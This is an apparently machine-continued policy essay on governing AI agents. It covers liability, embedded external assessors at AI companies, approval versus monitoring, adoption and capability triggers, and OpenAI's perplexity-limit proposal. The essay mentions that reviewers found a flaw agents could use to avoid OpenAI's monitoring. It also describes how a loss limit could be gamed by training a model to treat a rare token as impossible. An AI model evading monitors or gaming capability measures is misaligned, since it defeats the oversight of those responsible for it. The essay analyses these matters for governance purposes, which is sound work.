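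Agents can also interrupt their own work to ask the user a question. Claude Code does this at least twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic recommends that developers train models to do this, but warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. Self-interruption usefully supplements other safeguards when an agent is unsure, but it doesn't protect users from an agent that is working against them.

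Liability decides who pays when an agent does harm, which gives that party a reason to prevent it. A shop that is liable to its customers for a faulty refund agent still has to settle how the cost is shared with the agent's seller, the platform it runs on and the model's developer. In its guidance, IMDA asks organisations to define these responsibilities clearly in advance. Suppose an update makes the agent pay 300 refunds of $40 twice, which costs the shop $12,000. If the contract makes the supplier responsible for faults in updates, the shop can recover the money, and the supplier has a reason to test the next update more carefully. If the contract doesn't cover updates, the shop may have to sue.

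Liability takes effect after the harm, as in California's suit against OpenAI, and it works poorly when nobody can trace the harm to a particular agent, so logs and identities are useful here too. Because so many agents share the same models, as Stein notes, one flawed update could cause failures at thousands of firms on the same day, and the supplier might not have enough money to compensate them all.

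### Outside assessors

The strongest models are inside AI companies, where customers and most regulators cannot examine them. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside assessors work inside their companies. Both had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to independent assessment.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give METR staff "employee-like access". CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. OpenAI followed a month later with four organisations, as described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement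 learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models' internals during training. The table describes the other two.

| Assessor | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most internal systems, but not customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture | Its findings, without a company veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
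| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with training data and records of flagged behaviour | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, their raw reasoning and some internal tests | A report on released models only |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of its access in unusual detail. Transluce has access for six weeks from early December, takes no payment, and calls the access "not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff can study at least one internal-only model but can't publish anything about it. The unredacted report goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A regulator who wants to know about unreleased models would have to obtain that report, because the public version will not cover them.

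Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Zvi thinks OpenAI chose good assessors but didn't give them the full employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September.

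Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, makes a similar complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Von Arx says only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. This reply is reasonable for a first pilot, but if a standard existed by the second, OpenAI could no longer cite the lack of one to justify the same limits.

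Outside reviewers can find flaws in safeguards even with narrow access. In a three-week review last summer, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to avoid monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, though the reviewers haven't verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but only a broad summary was made public.

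The companies still choose who assesses them, and an assessor that hopes to be invited back has some reason to be lenient. A government could improve on this without building its own team of specialists by keeping a list of qualified assessors, choosing from it for each company, and receiving every report unredacted.

### Approving each action, or watching and stepping in

A rule for agents must specify how closely people supervise them. The simplest rule would require a person to approve every action. IMDA describes four levels of human involvement, applied below to the referral tool.

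| IMDA's level | What the nurse does |
|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Approves every ranking and every booking |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves each booking and can take over at any point |
| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps, such as downgrading a letter the doctor marked urgent |
| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing; the hospital checks a sample of bookings afterwards |

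Anthropic argues against requiring the top level by law. Experienced users of its coding agent approve fewer actions in advance but interrupt more, and the company concludes that compulsory approval of every action would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". It wants rules to focus on whether people are able to monitor an agent and intervene when it matters. IMDA partly agrees, calling continuous human oversight of all agent work impractical at scale.

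Human review is more practical when only irreversible actions need approval. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and a person needs ten seconds to approve each one. Approving them all would take more than five and a half hours, and few people would keep reading the requests for that long. In Anthropic's sample of calls from customers' agents, 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, the agent would take 16 irreversible actions a day, and approving only those would take under three minutes.

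The case for monitoring has weaknesses, though. Anthropic has a commercial interest in it, because customers who have to approve every action will use fewer of the agents it sells. Anthropic's evidence also comes mostly from programming, where mistakes are easier to catch than in law or medicine. Monitoring also depends on someone noticing when to intervene, and in the July breach it failed for two months at a company with more expertise than almost any hospital.

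Approval is also vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever a machine suggests. IMDA advises organisations to track how often people override the agent and how long they take to respond. A nurse who confirms 400 bookings a day in two seconds each and never changes one is not checking them. The hospital can test how many errors the nurse catches by adding 20 deliberately wrong bookings to the queue over a month and cancelling any that get through. If the nurse catches five, approval stops about a quarter of such mistakes.

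The best rule on this evidence requires approval for irreversible or high-stakes actions, and monitoring with a tested stop control for everything else. IMDA recommends approval at the same checkpoints, such as before deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount. The rule will burden some agents more than others. Almost everything a refund agent does moves money, so a shop would need a threshold, perhaps $100, below which the agent can issue refunds without approval.

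### Early rules and the wrong design

The main objection to acting early is that lawmakers will write rules for a design that developers are about to abandon. The best-known case is the EU AI Act, which the Commission proposed before ChatGPT came out. Agents change even faster. A rule drafted in February 2026 around Claude Code's approval prompts would have been out of date by August, when Anthropic changed the default. Officials could not keep a list of approved tools current either. Stein detected AI assistance in 6% of new servers for agent tools in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026, so developers can now produce new tools much faster than officials could check them.

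In the loss table, ruling now scores badly largely because of its loss of 4 on the slow path. If lawmakers could halve that loss by writing a rule that is cheap to follow and easy to correct, the expected loss of ruling now would fall from 2.8 to 2.2, slightly below the 2.3 for preparing. So the objection is strong against detailed early rules and much weaker against simple ones.

A simple rule specifies the result and leaves the method open. It might require an organisation to produce the log of any agent's last thousand actions within two working days, and to stop the agent within five minutes. An inspector can time both, whichever company made the agent. But such rules can be too vague. An inspector cannot test a duty to "ensure effective oversight", and a firm could claim to meet it with a dashboard that nobody uses.

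Singapore handles changing designs by revising its guidance often, which is easy because the guidance is voluntary. A legislature can get some of the same benefit by putting the duty in the law and the technical details in guidance that the regulator must review every year. Firms will reasonably complain that the details keep changing, but a yearly change to a log format is a smaller problem than a law that no longer describes the product.

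The objection is strongest for agent identity. If a law fixed a technical format now and developers later settled on another, every bank would have to support both. Legislators could instead leave the format to standards bodies and require only that a bank be able to tell an agent from its owner and cancel the agent's access. For the first few years, banks would then do this in incompatible ways, so an agent that works with several banks would need a separate identity for each.

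## Setting triggers and revising the plan

In the loss table, preparing a rule and waiting for a trigger was the best option only if the government noticed fast deployment in time. A badly designed trigger can fire when nothing has changed, or fail to fire while agents spread.

### A trigger that fires because the question changed

Suppose that in early 2025 an American agency had decided to bring a prepared rule into force once the Census Bureau's business survey showed 15% of firms using AI. The measured rate was about 10% in October 2025 and 17% the next time the Bureau asked, in November, so the rule would have taken effect. But the Bureau had broadened its question in between, and the St. Louis Fed attributes the jump to that change.

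At the old series' pace, the rate would have reached 15% between about September 2026 (with logistic growth) and January 2027 (with linear growth). The rule would therefore have come 10 to 14 months early. Requiring two rounds in a row above the threshold, a common precaution against noise, would not have prevented this, because the higher rate lasted.

The agency could have avoided the mistake by writing the survey's exact question into the trigger and suspending the trigger after any change in wording until someone reset the threshold. The new question gave a rate about 1.7 times as high, so 15% under the old wording is roughly 25% under the new one. American firms reached about 25% in late 2026, close to when the old series would have crossed 15%.

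The Bureau could also have measured the effect of the wording by asking half the firms in one round the old question and the other half the new one. With about 10,000 answers to each, the standard error of the difference would have been about half a percentage point, or somewhat more after weighting. The difference was about seven points, so one round would have been enough.

### The parts of a trigger

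A working trigger has an indicator, a threshold, a data source, a prepared action and someone obliged to act. The 15% rule had an indicator and a threshold, but when it would fire depended largely on the data source. Goldschlag reports that among customers of Ramp, an expense-management company, the share of businesses paying for AI rose from 6.6% at the beginning of 2023 to 26% by January 2025. On Ramp's data, the rate was already above 15% when the agency adopted the rule, so it would have taken effect immediately. Ramp's customers are not typical businesses, and Ramp could stop publishing at any time. The Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey has a much larger sample, but it did not publish its figures on AI use in 2020–2022 until autumn 2024, far too late for a trigger.

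The threshold has to allow for lead time, and a trigger is of little use without a prepared action. Suppose a ministry wants a duty in force by the time 40% of firms use AI, and adoption follows the fitted curve with a ceiling of 100%. If the rule is ready and firms need six months' notice, the trigger should be about 35%. If the ministry has to start a new law that takes 40 months, the trigger should have been about 14%, which American firms had already passed when the Bureau first asked its broader question.

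The plan also has to require someone to act, preferably a named official who must put the measure into effect within, for example, 30 days or publish the reasons for not doing so. It also needs to tell the official what to do when data are missing, as happened in 2025 when a government shutdown stopped the Census Bureau's survey for six weeks.

The thresholds below are illustrative, and a planner should replace them with values based on local data and lead times.

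| Indicator | Illustrative threshold | Data source | Prepared action | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of firms using agents | 20% of firms with 50 or more staff, in two rounds running | A new question in the national business survey | A duty to keep logs of agents' actions takes effect | Business minister |
| Share of agent tools that act | 75% of downloads, three months running | Monthly monitoring of public tools | Officials ask the publishers of the most-used tools for usage data | Head of the national AI safety institute |
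| Reported incidents | Ten serious incidents in a quarter | Compulsory reports from companies | An outside investigation begins | AI regulator |
| Use in a high-stakes sector | 10% of financial firms let agents start payments without approval | The supervisor's yearly survey | Firms must have a tested stop control and approve large payments | Financial supervisor |

No official survey yet measures the first indicator. The second stood at 65% in February 2026, by Stein's count. It would have crossed a 50% threshold during 2025, probably around August if it rose steadily. Downloads are weak evidence of what agents do, and anyone can inflate them with a script, so the prepared action is only to request better data.

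Small incident counts are noisy. If serious incidents happened independently, at an average of five a quarter, the count would reach ten by chance in about 3% of quarters, so a trigger set at ten would have about a 40% chance of a false alarm over four years. A new reporting duty would also raise the count without any change in harm, so the regulator should set the threshold after the first year of compulsory reports. Companies that know the threshold have a reason to leave incidents out, which the regulator can check for by inspecting a few companies' logs.

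For the fourth indicator, the Bank of England found broadly autonomous agents at only 2% of the firms that answered its survey. The survey runs every two years, so the share could pass 10% long before the next results. The table therefore assumes a yearly survey.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

Some measures must take effect before anyone uses a model, so their triggers must track capability instead of adoption. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed such a measure in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026. Perplexity falls as a model gets better at predicting text, and its logarithm is the pretraining loss. GPT-4's loss was about 0.91 on OpenAI's own code, so on average it was as uncertain about the next token (a word or piece of a word) as someone choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens (e^0.91). OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics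 at a loss of about 0.76, or 2.1 tokens.

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Developers would agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross it until they reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. This might be, for example, a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Two weeks after the loss figures came out, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued more broadly for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

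The proposal is incomplete as a trigger. Pachocki does not put a number on the first limit, and each company would measure its own models on its own data. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) also point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that the proposal does not say who would judge compliance, but they would still welcome it if a reasonable third party did.

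Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit, including that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's scores for four OpenAI models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

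| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the same pattern in three Claude Sonnet models, which had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

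Kaplan's second objection, as 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises it, is that a company could easily worsen its loss figure without weakening the model. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. More subtly, a company might train a model to treat one rare token as almost impossible. If that token made up one in 1,000 tokens of the test text and each appearance added 50 to the loss, the average loss would rise by 0.05. That would lift a model from 0.68 to 0.73, enough to pass a rule requiring a loss of at least 0.70, although it predicted the other tokens as well as before. Auditors could catch this by reading the training data and code, but Larsen and colleagues warn that some changes, such as a new way of splitting text into tokens, might be hard to classify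 as gaming or honest research.

The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan's figures make a convincing case against a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki never proposed one, and he acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining. The two disagree less than their exchange suggests. Kaplan would track the finished model's capability score, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, with independent auditors working inside the companies.

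A capability score can fail as a trigger too. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no scale on which each extra point means the same improvement. This matters more for claims about the pace of progress than for thresholds, which only need models to be in the right order. But a different mix of benchmarks could change that order. The margin of error can also be wider than the steps between models. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66, so nobody could have said whether that model had crossed a 16-hour threshold. A later model, Mythos Preview, reached the upper end of what METR's tasks could measure, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, so a 40-hour trigger could not fire without longer tasks. Anyone who sets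 a capability trigger should name a replacement test in advance.

### Thresholds in companies' safety frameworks

AI companies' safety frameworks are also sets of triggers. A company describes a dangerous capability, such as substantial help with making biological weapons, tests its new models for it, and promises stronger safeguards for any model that has it. Anthropic calls its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels. It released Opus 4.6 under level 3. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment* agrees with that decision but argues that the process for choosing the level is breaking down.

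Companies define many of these thresholds qualitatively, so people can disagree about whether a model has crossed one. Anthropic, for example, has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. After METR estimated in October that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote, as quoted by Zvi, that the threshold seemed to have "already been crossed". Outsiders can rarely settle these disagreements, because the company has the data. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

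The companies can also change their thresholds and promises. In March 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into two levels, one for automating an entry-level researcher's work and one for dramatically accelerating that research. A month later OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework stopped tracking persuasion as a risk category and let the company adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training models for which it lacked adequate safeguards.

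Some revisions are sensible, since a threshold written for older models can become meaningless. But a company that has just reached a limit has a reason to move it. Regulators could ask the company to judge its latest model under both the old and new thresholds and publish both results before switching, the same kind of overlap used when a survey question changes.

Anthropic has also slowed down without a numerical trigger. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on security by January. Outsiders have no measured value against which to check his judgment. Amodei also wants a federal law under which government agencies or licensed independent bodies test models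 and a regulator can ban the release of one that is too dangerous. Under such a law, people outside the company would supply the data for a trigger and be obliged to act on it.

Another of Amodei's proposals would make companies wait a set number of days before using a new model that advances the frontier for AI research. This rule would not require a risk threshold, though someone would still have to decide which models advance the frontier.

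### Scoring forecasts and deciding when to redo them

A planner should also check how accurate the forecasts behind the triggers are. For forecasts given as probabilities, the Brier score measures this as the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25.

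Suppose a planner gives an 80% chance that 30% of American firms will be using AI by December 2027, and a 30% chance that the regulator will receive ten serious incident reports in some quarter of that year. Suppose also that both events happen.

| Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of firms use AI | 0.8 | 1 | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| Ten incident reports in a quarter | 0.3 | 1 | (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 |
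| Average | | | 0.265 |

The planner scored slightly worse than someone who forecast 50% both times. The score would have been 0.065 if there had been fewer than ten incident reports, so two forecasts provide almost no information about skill. A ministry would need a few dozen forecasts, which it can collect faster by scoring many small questions.

Planners get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A planner who believes an event is 70% likely expects a score of 0.21 if they report 70%, and a worse score of 0.25 if they report 90%. The score does not show whether forecasts were too high or too low, so it is worth recording that separately. LEAP's experts repeatedly underestimated AI capabilities, and a forecaster who knows they tend to do the same can correct for it.

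Adoption forecasts are worth redoing about every six months. The share of American firms using AI rose by about 7 points over the past year, or 0.3 points per two-week round. The sampling error in comparing two rounds is larger, at about 0.4 points with 20,000 answers in each, or somewhat more after weighting. Over six months the rise is about 3.5 points, which is large enough to check against the forecast. Capability forecasts need revising at least quarterly because the trend can change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began growing 90% faster in April 2024. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend without revising it would have predicted only about half of the gains that followed. Planners should also redo a forecast whenever a trigger fires or a data source changes, and keep the old version so they can score it.

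### The data governments still lack on agents

Governments do not know what share of firms use agents, what those agents may do without approval, or how often they cause harm. Goldschlag makes eleven proposals for better American statistics on AI, including asking about AI in the Annual Business Survey every year, adding questions to the monthly Current Population Survey of more than 65,000 households, and arranging for AI companies to share usage data with statistical agencies. None is specific to agents, but the data-sharing proposal could be adapted to them. AI companies can often tell which customers run agents, and the agencies could match those customers to government business records to estimate agent use by firm size and industry. The estimate would leave out firms whose agents come built into other companies' software.

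Political support is mainly for data on jobs. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan and two bills in Congress would bring AI measurement together in an AI Workforce Research Hub, and a bipartisan group of senators has asked for counts of AI-related hires and layoffs. This work could easily leave out data on agents' permissions.

To track the harm agents do, Amodei proposes mandatory public reports of serious incidents. Stein's tool monitoring covers some of what agents can do, but the registry it draws on is used mostly in the West. Of the downloads Stein could locate, about half came from the United States, about 20% from Western Europe and 5% from China. A ministry in Nairobi or Dhaka would therefore learn little about its own country from this monitoring.

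A business survey could fill the first gap by asking, "In the last two weeks, did this business use software that changed a record, sent a message or made a payment without a person approving each step?" The question does not mention AI or agents, so it would still work if the government changed its definition of AI again. But it would also count ordinary automatic billing, so the survey would need a follow-up asking whether the software worked out the steps itself.
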